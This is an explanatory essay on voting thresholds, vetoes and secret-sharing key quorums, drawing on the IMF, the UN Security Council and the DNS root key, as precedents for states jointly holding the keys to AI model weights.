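# Voting thresholds and vetoes in international organisations as precedents for sharing the keys to AI model weights

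## Key shares, quorums and voting rules

A voting threshold is the number or share of votes that an organisation needs before it may act. A veto is the power of a single member to block action. Governments have written such rules into treaties for more than a century. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) needs 85 percent of its votes for some decisions, and any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can block a substantive resolution. Under some proposals for multinational artificial intelligence (AI) projects, several states would jointly hold the cryptographic key to an AI model. They would need to agree beforehand on a similar rule for how many of them it takes to use the key.

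The key would protect the model's weights, the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, stored as ordinary computer files. Anyone with the files and enough suitable chips can run the model, retrain it or pass on a copy without asking its developer. If the files are encrypted, they also need the key, so a country could store a complete copy of the model and still be unable to run it.

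A shared key appeals to states that fear being cut off from a model, or fear that a partner will act alone once it exists. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts American control at about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, a lead that mid-sized economies cannot close through national efforts alone. Even if they pool their money in a joint project, they still depend on whichever country hosts the machines. To guard against an American takeover of the data centres, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) suggests splitting the encrypted weights among nine founding states (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system able to do essentially all economically useful work). Most states would have both fears, which makes the threshold hard to set, because the fear of being cut off favours requiring few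 signatures and the fear of a partner acting alone favours requiring many.

### Splitting a key

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) introduced the standard method for splitting a key into shares. The paper starts with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. Padlocks are impractical here, because there must be a lock for every possible group of five that none of the five can open but each of the other six can. That takes 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

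Shamir replaced the locks with points on a curve. The smallest interesting case is 2-of-3, in which three states each hold one key share (a piece of the key, useless alone) and any two can recover the key. Suppose the key is the number 7. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a slope at random, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. The first state receives the line's height at x = 1, which is 10. The second receives the height at x = 2, which is 13, and the third receives the height at x = 3, which is 16. The key is the height at x = 0, which nobody receives. If the first and third states combine their shares, they can work out that the line rises by 6 between x = 1 and x = 3, so its slope is 3 and its height at x = 0 is 10 − 3 = 7.

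A single state has only one point, and lines of every slope pass through it. To make the secrecy exact, Shamir does the arithmetic modulo a prime number, keeping only the remainder after division by that prime. With the prime 17, the three shares stay the same. For the state whose share is 10, the key could be any whole number from 0 to 16, and each fits exactly one slope. All seventeen are equally likely, and no amount of computing power narrows the choice.

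Higher thresholds use polynomials of higher degree. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and m points determine a polynomial of degree m − 1. This creates a key-share quorum, written m-of-n, in which any m of the n holders can use the key and fewer cannot. Any n − m + 1 holders can block its use by refusing, because only m − 1 holders remain, one short of the threshold.

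| Rule | Holders who can unlock | Holders who can block | Lost shares the key survives | Stolen shares the key survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3-of-7 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 6-of-9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 9-of-9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

Losing a share has the same effect in this arithmetic as a government voting no. Unanimity, the last row, gives every holder a veto, which Shamir warned "can paralyze the activities of the group". A bare majority balances the risks of blockage and theft. Under a 4-of-7 rule, the key is still recoverable and secret even if three shares are destroyed and a thief copies three of the remaining four.

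Some holders can have more shares than others. Shamir's example is a company that gives its president three shares, each vice-president two and each ordinary executive one, with three shares needed to sign a cheque. The president can sign alone, a vice-president needs one colleague, and ordinary executives need two. The full list of groups able to use a key is called its access structure, and an m-of-n quorum is the simplest kind.

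Membership can also change while the key stays the same. A new random curve through the key produces new shares, which do not combine with the old ones. However, m old shares together could still reconstruct the key. Shamir notes that a departing executive's share is gone only when the executive has made it inaccessible even to himself, a condition that would be hard for a departing government to accept.

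### Using a key without assembling it

In the cheque example, a signing machine accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque, and then destroys its copy. The machine holds the whole key while it signs, so anyone who has tampered with it can keep a copy.

Threshold decryption lets holders decrypt a message without assembling the key. In the 2-of-3 case, the key equals one and a half times the first share minus half the third (15 − 8 = 7), and every qualifying group has a fixed recipe like this. Some encryption systems therefore let each holder apply its own share to the encrypted message and pass on only the result. Combining the results by the same recipe produces the decrypted message. In *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, Brandão and Peralta (2026) define all such schemes as joint computations that perform the key's function "without combining the private/secret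 key in any single place".

The techniques are well studied, but official guidance is at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has called for designs to inform later recommendations. It hosted 24 preview talks in September and October 2026, with full submissions still to come. Better threshold cryptography would also not protect the weights on the machine that loads the model. A frontier model is so large that engineers would probably encrypt it under an ordinary file key and use threshold decryption only to unlock that key. The machine would then have both the file key and the readable weights, even if the master key stayed secure.

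### The internet's root key

One key quorum has operated publicly since 2010 in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as those of websites into numerical addresses. A security extension, DNSSEC, adds signatures so that computers can check the answers. The chain of signatures ends in a single key for the top of the system, the root-zone key signing key. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) operates this key under contract from ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names. This work is known as IANA. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, the current key took over signing on 11 October 2026.

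IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets two quorums for the root zone's key signing key (KSK). Activating the hardware that contains the key requires three of seven Crypto Officers, and recovering the key that encrypts the backups requires five of seven Recovery Key Share Holders. All of them must be independent of PTI, ICANN and Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. Each of the two secure sites, in Virginia and California, has its own seven officers. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* names the fourteen officers, who come from thirteen countries, including Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka. It also names the seven recovery holders, one of them from China, and twelve people in reserve.

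Only the recovery quorum uses secret sharing in Shamir's sense. Each recovery holder keeps a smart card with a fragment of the backup key. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* explains that a Crypto Officer instead keeps the key to a safe deposit box containing the credential that activates the hardware. The credential's PIN is not secret, because the public policy sets it to 11223344 on every card. The signing key is stored whole inside a tamper-resistant device, and the officers control its use by attending in person.

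The table helps explain why the two thresholds differ. Signing happens about four times a year, so the rule has to allow for absences, and 3-of-7 tolerates four. Recovery should almost never happen, so it can have a stricter 5-of-7 rule, under which a thief needs five cards. However, losing three cards would make a recovery quorum impossible. According to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*, IANA starts planning to split the backup key again once more than one share is missing.

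*Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, an option that the US government published in 2008, would have divided the root key among several organisations. The system that went live instead has one operator and a panel of individuals, and the pandemic showed how much depends on that operator. ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) record a board meeting in April of that year at which travel bans threatened the next signing ceremony. Without the ceremony, validation of signatures would have begun to fail worldwide in July. The board approved a sequence of fallbacks, and ICANN proceeded with the third, a ceremony run by staff in the Los Angeles area. Kühne (2020) reports that four outside representatives handed their credentials to IANA staff, who acted as their surrogates. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* (2020) adds that the staff produced nine months of signatures instead of the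 usual three, so that no further ceremony would be needed that year.

ICANN did this openly, with an outside auditor, a live stream and wide consultation. But its designers had built the sites to allow staff-only ceremonies in a disaster, and an internal ICANN committee had revised the governing procedures ten days before the board met. The quorum protects strongly against secret misuse by a few insiders, but much less against an operator that decides to proceed without it.

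### Measuring votes

Treaty bodies mostly decide by counting votes, and members often have different numbers of votes, which is called weighted voting. For example, a body might have four members, A, B, C and D, with 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes respectively. A winning coalition is any group with enough votes to pass a decision. Four members can form sixteen coalitions, counting the empty group. If a decision needs 6 of the 10 votes, seven coalitions win: AB, AC, ABC, ABD, ACD, BCD and ABCD. If it needs 8, only ABC, ABD and ABCD win.

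A body's power to act is the fraction of coalitions that win, which measures how easily it can make decisions. Raising the threshold from 6 votes to 8 lowers this fraction from 7/16 to 3/16. A blocking minority is a group just large enough to stop a decision, and its size is found by the same subtraction as for key shares. At a threshold of 6, blocking takes five votes (10 − 6 + 1), so A needs a partner, and B and C can block together. At 8, it takes three votes, so A and B each have a veto, and C and D can block together.

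The Banzhaf index measures how this power divides among the members. Lionel Penrose invented it in 1946 and John Banzhaf reintroduced it in 1965. *Calculating Power* computes the index by listing the winning coalitions, marking as critical every member whose departure would turn a win into a loss, and dividing each member's marks by the total. In the coalition ABD at a threshold of 6, for example, A and B are critical but D is not, because A and B have seven votes without D.

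| | Threshold 6 | Threshold 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Power to act | 7/16 (44%) | 3/16 (19%) |
| Votes needed to block | 5 | 3 |
| Members with a veto | none | A and B |
| Banzhaf index of A (4 votes) | 5/12 (42%) | 3/8 (37.5%) |
| Banzhaf index of B (3 votes) | 3/12 (25%) | 3/8 (37.5%) |
| Banzhaf index of C (2 votes) | 3/12 (25%) | 1/8 (12.5%) |
| Banzhaf index of D (1 vote) | 1/12 (8%) | 1/8 (12.5%) |

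Felsenthal and Machover, two theorists of voting power, call it a fallacy to equate power with weight, and their point holds even in this small body. B has one more vote than C but no more power when the threshold is 6, and C has twice as many votes as D but the same power when it is 8.

The higher threshold gives A a veto, but A's index falls because B also gains a veto and the index only divides up a fixed total. The index does not show that the body as a whole now has more difficulty passing decisions, so it should be read alongside the power to act. It also treats every coalition as equally likely, although allies do not vote at random.

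Diplomats use "quorum" differently, to mean the number of members who must be present before a body may vote (a meeting quorum). A body can easily meet this quorum and still be far short of the votes it needs to adopt a decision.

### Four questions for each case

No group of governments is publicly known to hold shares of a key to a frontier model's weights. The holders of the DNS root key are private individuals whom ICANN's affiliate chose for their standing among network engineers, so their record is weak evidence of how states behave. Evidence on states has to come from bodies that share other things, such as money, legal authority, nuclear fuel and satellites. The analogy is imperfect, partly because governments can reverse a vote more easily than they can recover a copied file.

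We can compare such different bodies by asking who can release the asset, who can block its release, what happens to it if the threshold is not reached (the default outcome), and who physically or legally holds it, whatever their voting rights (the custodian).

PTI, under ICANN, is the custodian of the root key. Any three officers at either site can release a signature with the staff's help, while blocking one takes five officers at each site, ten people in all. If signing is blocked, the existing signatures run out within months and parts of the internet stop resolving names. A deadlock therefore harms everyone, and the pressure to find a way round it is intense. A key to model weights could have the opposite default. If the weights stay locked until enough states agree, a state that prefers them locked need only do nothing.

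## The International Monetary Fund: 85 percent and the United States veto

The IMF lends to governments that have run short of foreign currency. Its 191 members supply most of the money, share one of the world's largest stocks of gold, and decide how to use both by weighted voting. The most important decisions need 85 percent of all votes. The United States has 16.49 percent, so it can block any of these decisions alone, although the IMF's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, gives no country a veto by name.

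### From subscriptions to votes

Each member pays a subscription, its IMF quota, which roughly follows the size of its economy. The IMF counts quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), a unit based on a basket of five major currencies. A member gets one vote for every SDR 100,000 of its quota, plus basic votes, currently 1,452 for every member.

*IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* (Yaregal, 2026) reports Ethiopia's quota as SDR 300.7 million. This carries 3,007 votes, and basic votes bring the total to 4,459, or 0.09 percent of all votes. The IMF's *United States and the IMF* lists the quota of the United States, the largest member, as SDR 82,994.2 million, which carries 829,942 votes, or 831,394 with basic votes.

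Basic votes matter most to the smallest members. Tuvalu has 1,477 votes, and only 25 of them come from its quota. Basic votes slightly reduce the largest members' share of the vote, which is why the United States has 17.4 percent of the quotas but 16.49 percent of the votes.

If every member except the United States supported a proposal, it would have 83.51 percent of the votes. That is about 75,000 votes short of the threshold, a gap larger than Australia's entire vote. The American veto therefore results from the combination of the country's voting share and the threshold, and it would disappear if the share fell to 15 percent or the threshold fell to 83.5 percent.

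The 85 percent is a share of total voting power, so a member's absence has the same effect as a no vote. Ordinary decisions need only a majority of the votes cast, which excludes absent members.

### What each majority controls

The IMF's *Financial Operations* (2016) lists the financial decisions that need a 70 or 85 percent majority. The table also includes the ordinary majority and the few matters for which the Articles require the consent of the member concerned or of every member.

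| Threshold | Further condition | Main decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50% of votes cast | None | Most loans and policies; admitting members; extending the deadline for consent to a quota increase |
| 70% of all votes | None | Interest charges; the SDR interest rate; the method of valuing the SDR; postponing repayments; suspending a member's voting rights |
| 85% of all votes | None | Selling gold or accepting it in payment; creating SDRs; changing the principle behind the SDR's value |
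| 85% of all votes | Consent of each member whose quota changes | Changing quotas |
| 85% of all votes | A majority of governors | Expelling a member |
| 85% of all votes | Three-fifths of members | Amending the Articles |
| All members | None | Amending the right to leave, the rule that no quota changes without its owner's consent, or a similar rule on fixed exchange rates |

Most loans need only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States cannot block one by its own vote. It has plenty of informal influence over lending, but a borrower it dislikes can still get its money if enough other members vote in favour.

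Amendments need a double majority, of members and of weighted votes. The threshold for members is three-fifths of 191, or 115, so any 77 members can block an amendment, even the 77 smallest, which together have less than 5 percent of the votes. Small states have no such collective veto over gold sales or the creation of SDRs, where only weighted votes count.

Unanimity covers very little. It protects a member's right to leave and its right to refuse a change in its subscription. A state might not have joined without these guarantees.

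Two bodies apply these thresholds. The IMF's *IMF Members' Quotas and Voting Power* describes the Board of Governors, which normally meets once a year and has one governor from each member, usually its finance minister or central bank head. The governors delegate most powers to the Executive Board, a smaller body of resident directors. A few directors, including the American one, represent a single country. The others represent groups of countries and must cast all of their group's votes as a block, so a small country that opposes its group's director cannot register a no vote on the Executive Board.

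### Gold, SDRs and quotas

The IMF holds about 90 million ounces of gold, roughly 2,800 tonnes. Much of it came from early subscriptions, a quarter of which members normally paid in gold. The IMF keeps the gold unless 85 percent of the votes favour a sale. This default suits a member that prefers the status quo and does little harm to the others, because the IMF can lend without using the gold.

The Articles required the IMF to keep its gold in depositories chosen by the members with the largest quotas. At the start, at least half had to be in the United States, where the IMF has its headquarters. This made the United States the main custodian as well as the largest voter. Its legal power to block a sale is separate from its physical possession of the gold, and other members have had to trust it with both.

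Members have released a large part of the gold once, in the late 1970s, when they disposed of 50 million ounces, a third of the stock at the time. Half went back to members at the old official price, in proportion to their quotas, and the IMF sold the other half, mostly at auction, to fund cheap loans to poor countries. The majority required still depends on how the money is used. According to *Financial Operations*, moving certain gold profits into the IMF's general funds takes 70 percent of the votes, whereas spending them on aid to developing members takes 85.

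IMF members vote on whether to create SDRs. The SDR is a reserve asset as well as a unit of account, and a government can exchange its SDRs for another member's currency. If 85 percent of the votes favour an allocation, the IMF credits new SDRs to members in proportion to their quotas. The largest allocation, in August 2021, was SDR 456.5 billion, then worth about $650 billion. After an allocation, each member may use its SDRs without asking the others again, so the threshold controls the release of SDRs but almost nothing that happens afterwards.

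The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* calls quotas "the bedrock of IMF funding". The IMF supplements them with the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB), a standing credit line from some of its members, and with bilateral loans. Governors with 85 percent of the votes must adopt any general increase in quotas. Members must then consent in writing to their own increases, and the governors' resolution can set a minimum level of consent before anyone's quota rises. For the increase agreed in 2023, that minimum is 85 percent of all quotas. The American position is slightly stronger at this stage than in the governors' vote, because the other members together hold only 82.6 percent of quotas.

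### Where the 85 percent came from

Under the original Articles of 1944, changing quotas required four-fifths of the votes, and amending the Articles required three-fifths of the members holding four-fifths of the votes. The United States had roughly a third of the votes at the time, far more than it needed to block either.

The amendment that created the SDR, drafted in 1968 and in force from 1969, introduced the 85 percent majority. The six members of the European Economic Community, especially France and West Germany, worried that the United States would use the new asset to finance its deficits. As surplus countries, they would have to accept SDRs in exchange for their own currencies. Together they had about 16 percent of the votes, enough to block a decision at 85 percent but not at 80. The United States had nearly 22 percent and could block at either level, so the higher threshold for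 SDR allocations was a concession to the Europeans. The same amendment also raised the majority for general quota increases to 85 percent.

The majority for amending the Articles stayed at four-fifths until a second round of amendments, which took effect in 1978, raised it to 85 percent. A common explanation is that the United States wanted the higher threshold to protect its veto while its share was shrinking. The voting figures are consistent with this explanation. A quota review agreed in 1976 doubled the share of the main oil exporters to about 10 percent, and much of the increase came from the industrial countries' share. The American quota became SDR 8.4 billion out of about 39 billion. Each member also had 250 basic votes, which left the United States with approximately 19.9 percent of the votes. At a four-fifths threshold, the other members would have had just enough votes to amend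 the Articles over American objections.

The explanation therefore holds for amendments, as far as numbers and timing can establish a motive, but it is wrong about the origin of the 85 percent rule. The threshold already existed when the United States needed it, and it let six European countries block SDRs.

Other countries also gained from the 1978 change. Britain, West Germany and France together had nearly 17 percent of the votes, so the three could now block an amendment on their own. When a country raises a threshold to protect itself, it also makes blocking easier for everyone else.

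Groups of other members can still block decisions together. In the vote table in Petróczy (2025), *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, Japan, China and Germany have a combined 17.5 percent, and the 27 members of the European Union have about 25.5 percent. The five original BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) have 14.1 percent, just short of a blocking minority. The five that had joined them by January 2025 (Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, the United Arab Emirates and Indonesia) bring the group to 16.8 percent, slightly more than the United States. But the United States can block without anyone's agreement, while the BRICS countries need ten governments with very different interests to cooperate, and losing China, India, Russia or Brazil alone would take them below 15 percent.

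### What a power index misses

Dóra Gréta Petróczy calculated the Banzhaf index of voting power for all 191 members at every threshold from 50 to 87 percent. With a simple majority, the American index is 23.26 percent, well above the American share of the votes. At the 85 percent threshold, it is only 2.91 percent, the same as for Japan, China and Germany, which seems paradoxical because the United States has a veto there.

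| Member | Share of votes | Banzhaf index at 50% | Banzhaf index at 85% | Winning coalitions it can break at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.49% | 23.26% | 2.91% | All |
| Japan | 6.14% | 5.54% | 2.91% | Over 99% |
| China | 6.08% | 5.49% | 2.91% | Over 99% |
| Germany | 5.31% | 4.84% | 2.91% | Over 99% |
| France | 4.03% | 3.70% | 2.89% | About 99% |
| India | 2.63% | 2.43% | 2.73% | About 94% |
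| Brazil | 2.22% | 2.05% | 2.59% | About 89% |

The last column is calculated from her figures. At an 85 percent threshold, no coalition can win without the United States, so the United States is critical in every winning coalition. Dividing another member's index by the American index therefore gives the fraction of winning coalitions in which that member is also critical. For Brazil, this is 2.59 divided by 2.91, or 89 percent.

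Brazil scores so high because the index treats every coalition as equally likely, as if each of the 191 members voted by tossing a coin. Almost none of the possible coalitions reach 85 percent, and most that do exceed it only slightly. A coalition with 86 percent, for example, loses if Brazil leaves. On average, about 34 members are critical in each winning coalition, and the index divides the credit among them. The United States therefore scores less than 3 percent, even though it can always block a decision.

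IMF members negotiate first and usually vote on a text that nearly everyone accepts. A proposal opposed only by Japan passes with 93.86 percent of the vote, while one opposed only by the United States fails with 83.51 percent. The index gives almost no weight to such near-unanimous votes, although they are the usual case, because it assumes that members vote at random and averages over millions of improbable coalitions. A better measure for this purpose would be the number of other members a country needs in order to block a proposal, which is zero for the United States and at least two for Japan.

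The IMF's overall power to act, meaning the share of all possible coalitions that can pass a decision, falls steeply as the threshold rises. It is about half at a threshold of 50 percent, and Petróczy finds that it falls to 26.16 percent at a threshold of 58 percent and 20.48 percent at 60 percent. At 85 percent, an approximation from her vote table gives about three winning coalitions in a million. That figure greatly exaggerates the difficulty, since the IMF does occasionally pass such decisions, but it shows how little disagreement the rule allows.

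Petróczy builds on the work of Dennis Leech, who applied the same index to the IMF in 2002. By her summary, he found that the United States had much more power than its share of the votes would suggest, and concluded that the 85 percent requirement severely limits the IMF's ability to make decisions. These findings are compatible because the largest member needs the fewest partners to win a simple-majority vote, while a high threshold makes it easier for that member and others to block decisions they oppose. Later work by Dennis and Robert Leech found that restoring basic votes to their original weight would help poor countries but still leave the United States with outsized power.

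Other measures rank countries differently. Petróczy also describes a study by Fuad Aleskerov and colleagues that gives more weight to coalitions of countries with close political and economic ties. At a threshold of 85 percent, it ranks the group of countries led by the Netherlands above the United States. Few diplomats would believe this, which is a reason to read any single index with caution.

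### The second lock, in Congress

A US law, the Bretton Woods Agreements Act of 1945, adds a condition that is not in the Articles. The US government may not agree to a change in the American quota or to an amendment of the Articles unless Congress authorises it. Later legislation applied a similar requirement to gold sales. Other countries also consult their parliaments, but Congress is the only legislature that can hold up the whole membership on its own.

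In 1999 the IMF wanted to pay for debt relief by selling gold on the open market. Congress was unwilling to authorise this, partly because gold producers feared a fall in the price. The IMF instead sold 12.9 million ounces to Brazil and Mexico, which immediately handed the gold back to repay loans, so the IMF recorded a profit and kept the gold. Selling gold and accepting it in payment each required 85 percent of the vote, and Congress authorised the American vote. An ordinary sale was easier in 2009. Congress approved it in June, the Executive Board followed in September, and the IMF had sold 403 tonnes by the end of 2010.

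Congress lets the government support an allocation of SDRs without new legislation if the American share, over a period that usually lasts five years, is no larger than the American quota. In 2021 the United States received about SDR 79.5 billion, just under its quota of SDR 83 billion. Other members wanted to help poor countries through the pandemic, and the $650 billion they agreed on was close to the most they could create without a vote in Congress, so an American statute in effect set the size of the global allocation.

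In December 2010 the governors approved a doubling of quotas, with a shift towards emerging economies, and an amendment under which members would elect all the executive directors. The quota increase needed consent from members with only 70 percent of the quotas, but the governors had tied it to the amendment, which needed 85 percent of the votes. The Obama administration supported the reform, but Congress did not act on it for five years, which delayed a package that most members had accepted.

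On 17 December 2015, the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2015) proposed another six-month extension. The next day, Congress approved the reform in a large spending law. The amendment took effect on 26 January 2016, and members could begin to pay their larger subscriptions.

### The 2023 quota increase

On 15 December 2023 the governors adopted a new 50 percent quota increase for every member. Because all quotas would rise in the same proportion, no member's share would change and the American veto would be as strong as before. The increase would largely move American money from the NAB into the quota, with no budgetary outlay by Congress (Lawder, 2026). It stalled even though it posed little threat to the United States.

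Members first had until 15 November 2024 to consent to their quota increases. A week before that deadline, the Executive Board extended it to 15 May 2025, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (March 2025). The IMF's paper of May 2025 reports that 109 members with 70.22 percent of the quotas had consented by 30 April, and the deadline moved to November. By 29 October, 132 members with 72.78 percent had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (November 2025). The 23 members who consented in those six months added only about two and a half percentage points.

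Italy, Mexico and Argentina were among the other members that had not consented by October 2025. If they and every other member except the United States had consented, the total would have been 82.6 percent. The IMF also listed Afghanistan, Myanmar and Venezuela, which together have about 1 percent of the quotas, as unable to consent at that stage. Because the threshold is a share of all quotas, the remaining members then needed only about 14 percent to block, instead of 15. Any rule that requires a fixed total becomes harder to satisfy when some holders cannot act, whatever the reason.

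A second condition is that participants with 90 percent of the NAB's credit must agree to reduce their credit lines when the quotas rise. The reduction prevents members from having to provide the same money twice. By October 2025, 38 of the 40 participants had agreed. The other two, one of them the United States, held 16.10 percent of the credit.

The IMF continued to lend. Its November 2025 paper describes it as "adequately resourced", because most of its bilateral lenders had extended their loans until the quota increase takes effect or, in many cases, until the end of 2027 at the latest. Six of the 42 lenders had yet to complete their extensions, which had temporarily reduced lending capacity by about 2 percent. These loans limit the damage from a blocked decision, so Congress has not faced a crisis that would force a vote. If the IMF had been about to run out of money, the pressure would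 have been closer to what ICANN faced in 2020, when the internet's signatures were due to expire.

The deadlines do not force a decision either, because the Executive Board can extend them by a majority of the votes cast. According to a later IMF paper on the same increase, all extensions under the previous review were for six months from 2011 to 2019 and have been for a year since 2020. As of October 2025, two members had still not consented to that earlier increase, and the Executive Board extended the period for them again in May 2026, more than ten years after the increase took effect. Because completing a quota increase takes 85 percent but extending the deadline takes only a simple majority, the United States can delay a proposal indefinitely but cannot make the other members abandon it.

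In 2026 the American government again supported the increase but did not get it through Congress. A spending law passed in March left it out, as Lawder reports, and the request reappeared in an appendix to the president's budget for the following year. On 8 May the Executive Board moved the deadline for consent to 15 November 2026, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) summarises a statement of 14 October in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States was still working to secure approval from Congress.

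The legislative calendar made approval before the deadline unlikely. KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026), which summarises the Senate committee's version of the spending bill, appeared on 18 November, three days after the deadline. It is unclear what the Executive Board decided by 15 November. The Board had extended the period at all four earlier deadlines, so a fifth extension would have been routine.

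### Should the United States keep its veto?

One argument for the veto is that Congress might contribute less if other countries could sell the IMF's gold or create new claims on the dollar without American agreement. The United States supplies more than a sixth of the quotas. Petróczy cites a model by Brock Blomberg and Lawrence Broz in which rich countries contribute more when their votes depend on their contributions, because they gain control over how the IMF uses the money. This supports weighted voting, but it does not show that the largest contributor needs to be able to block decisions alone. Japan contributes about 6.5 percent of the quotas without a veto of its own, and it consented to the 2023 quota increase.

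A better argument is that the veto is narrow. It covers gold, SDRs, quotas and the constitution, and leaves most lending to a simple majority. Members can live with a slow procedure for selling gold, because a sale can wait. Delay does more harm with quotas, which have to grow with the world economy if the IMF is to remain useful. The veto over quotas has pushed the IMF towards borrowed money, which Lawder describes as less readily available in a crisis than quota resources.

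The main argument against it is about legitimacy. In September 2026 the finance ministers and central bank governors of the BRICS countries called for the governance of the IMF and the World Bank to reflect changes in the world economy. Reporting on the call, the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026) added that the United States opposes a redistribution of quotas because it might lose its power to veto any IMF decision. This overstates the veto, since most of the IMF's business needs only a simple majority, but the United States does have an incentive to oppose redistribution. The present quota formula weights economic output at 50 percent, openness to trade and finance at 30 percent, the variability of foreign receipts at 15 percent and reserves at 5 percent. The American economy is very large but relatively closed, and by one estimate applying the formula in full would cut the American share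 to 13.99 percent.

Washington has not defended the old distribution outright. Bessent wants a new formula under which shares reflect each member's position in the world economy. The 2023 agreement also promised work on such a formula, and in April the IMF's members adopted principles for future reforms, the *Diriyah Guiding Principles on IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* (2026). The effect on shares would depend heavily on how the formula measured a member's position. A formula based mainly on output at market exchange rates would favour the United States, which produces about a quarter of the world total, and would probably raise China's share too. Both governments could then call the result fair, but the smaller European countries would lose votes.

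Lowering the threshold would also end the veto. Petróczy calculates that at 58 percent the American index would be 16.94 percent, very close to the American share of the votes, and that the indices of all 191 members would be about as close to their vote shares as any threshold can bring them. She judges thresholds by how well power matches votes, which is a separate question from how hard it should be to sell the gold. A member worried about an irreversible sale might reasonably prefer a threshold that fails her test. David Rapkin and Jonathan Strand have instead proposed requiring a double majority of members and votes, which would give the many small states more influence without changing anyone's quota.

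The United States can block all of these changes, because a new threshold or a double majority requires an amendment and a redistribution of quotas requires 85 percent of the votes. If the American share fell to 13.99 percent, the United States could keep its veto only with a threshold above 86.01 percent. It could make that increase a condition of its agreement, and the 1978 amendment would be the precedent.

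## The UN Security Council: the permanent members' veto and two ways round it

The UN Security Council is responsible for international peace and security. The UN Charter names five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and each can block a substantive decision alone while the Charter remains in force. This veto does not depend on a member's share of the votes, whereas the United States can block certain IMF decisions only because it holds more than 15 percent of the votes there.

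The Council mostly decides whether to authorise actions such as sanctions, peacekeeping missions or the use of force. It has also controlled access to large sums of money. After the 1991 Gulf War it supervised Iraq's oil revenue, and in 2025 its rules determined whether governments had to freeze Iranian assets again. In both cases the permanent members had agreed in advance to procedures that changed how the veto worked.

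### Nine votes, and no permanent member against

The General Assembly elects the Council's ten non-permanent members for two-year terms. Under Article 27 of the Charter, each of the fifteen members has one vote. Procedural decisions need any nine votes, while all other decisions need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members".

A draft resolution can fail because too few members support it or because a permanent member votes against it. The UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) counts a permanent member's no vote as a veto only if the draft otherwise had enough votes to pass. A draft needed seven votes out of eleven until 1965, when the Council grew to its present size.

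On 30 October 2026 the Council rejected two drafts, one because of a veto and the other for lack of votes. Both concerned the UN peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara, which Morocco annexed in 1975. Lederer (2026) reports in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* that the American draft backed autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty and would have closed the mission on 30 April 2027. Russia vetoed it. A Russian draft to extend the mission for a year then received three votes in favour, six short of the nine it needed, with one against and eleven abstentions.

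Both drafts would have extended the mission's mandate, one by six months and the other by a year. Without a new resolution, it expired as scheduled the next day.

### Why smaller states accepted the veto

The Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed on the veto at Yalta in February 1945. When about fifty states met in San Francisco that spring to finish the Charter, many of the smaller ones objected. *Living with the Veto* (2026), by the independent New York research organisation Security Council Report, describes their complaints. They thought the veto violated the equality of sovereign states and that a fixed list of permanent members would become outdated. Some also opposed extending the veto to the peaceful settlement of disputes.

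The veto had some advantages for smaller states. In the UN's predecessor, the League of Nations, any member of the governing council could block action, so giving a veto to only five countries made it easier to act. The United States had never joined the League, and smaller states wanted the strongest countries in the new organisation. They also understood that enforcement might involve the great powers' armed forces, and that those powers would want to be able to refuse. The governments sponsoring the conference said that the permanent members could not be expected to act "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred".

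But the smaller states had little choice. The American senator Tom Connally told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to say, "We tore up the Charter!" He then tore up his own copy of the draft. In committee, thirty delegations voted for the formula, two voted against it and fifteen abstained.

Article 27 further limits the veto by requiring members to abstain from decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes to which they are parties. Permanent members have mostly disregarded the spirit of this rule. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a draft resolution about its own invasion of Ukraine.

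### When a permanent member abstains

Read literally, "concurring votes" would require all five permanent members to vote in favour. The Council abandoned this reading almost at once, in April 1946, when the Soviet Union abstained on a resolution about Spain and the other members treated the resolution as adopted.

From January 1950 the Soviet Union boycotted the Council because the government in Taiwan still held China's seat. The Soviet ambassador was therefore not there to veto the resolutions in June and July that recommended members help South Korea resist the North's invasion. He returned in August. The Soviet government argued that the resolutions were invalid, but the military operation went ahead.

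A permanent member that wants to stop a resolution has to vote against it, because abstaining does not count as a veto. The International Court of Justice settled this in its 1971 opinion on Namibia, which South Africa was occupying. The Council had asked for the opinion by twelve votes to none, with the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom among the three abstainers. South Africa argued that the request was void because two permanent members had not concurred. The judges disagreed, finding that the Council's members, including the permanent ones, had consistently treated a voluntary abstention as no bar to a resolution, and that UN members had generally accepted this practice.

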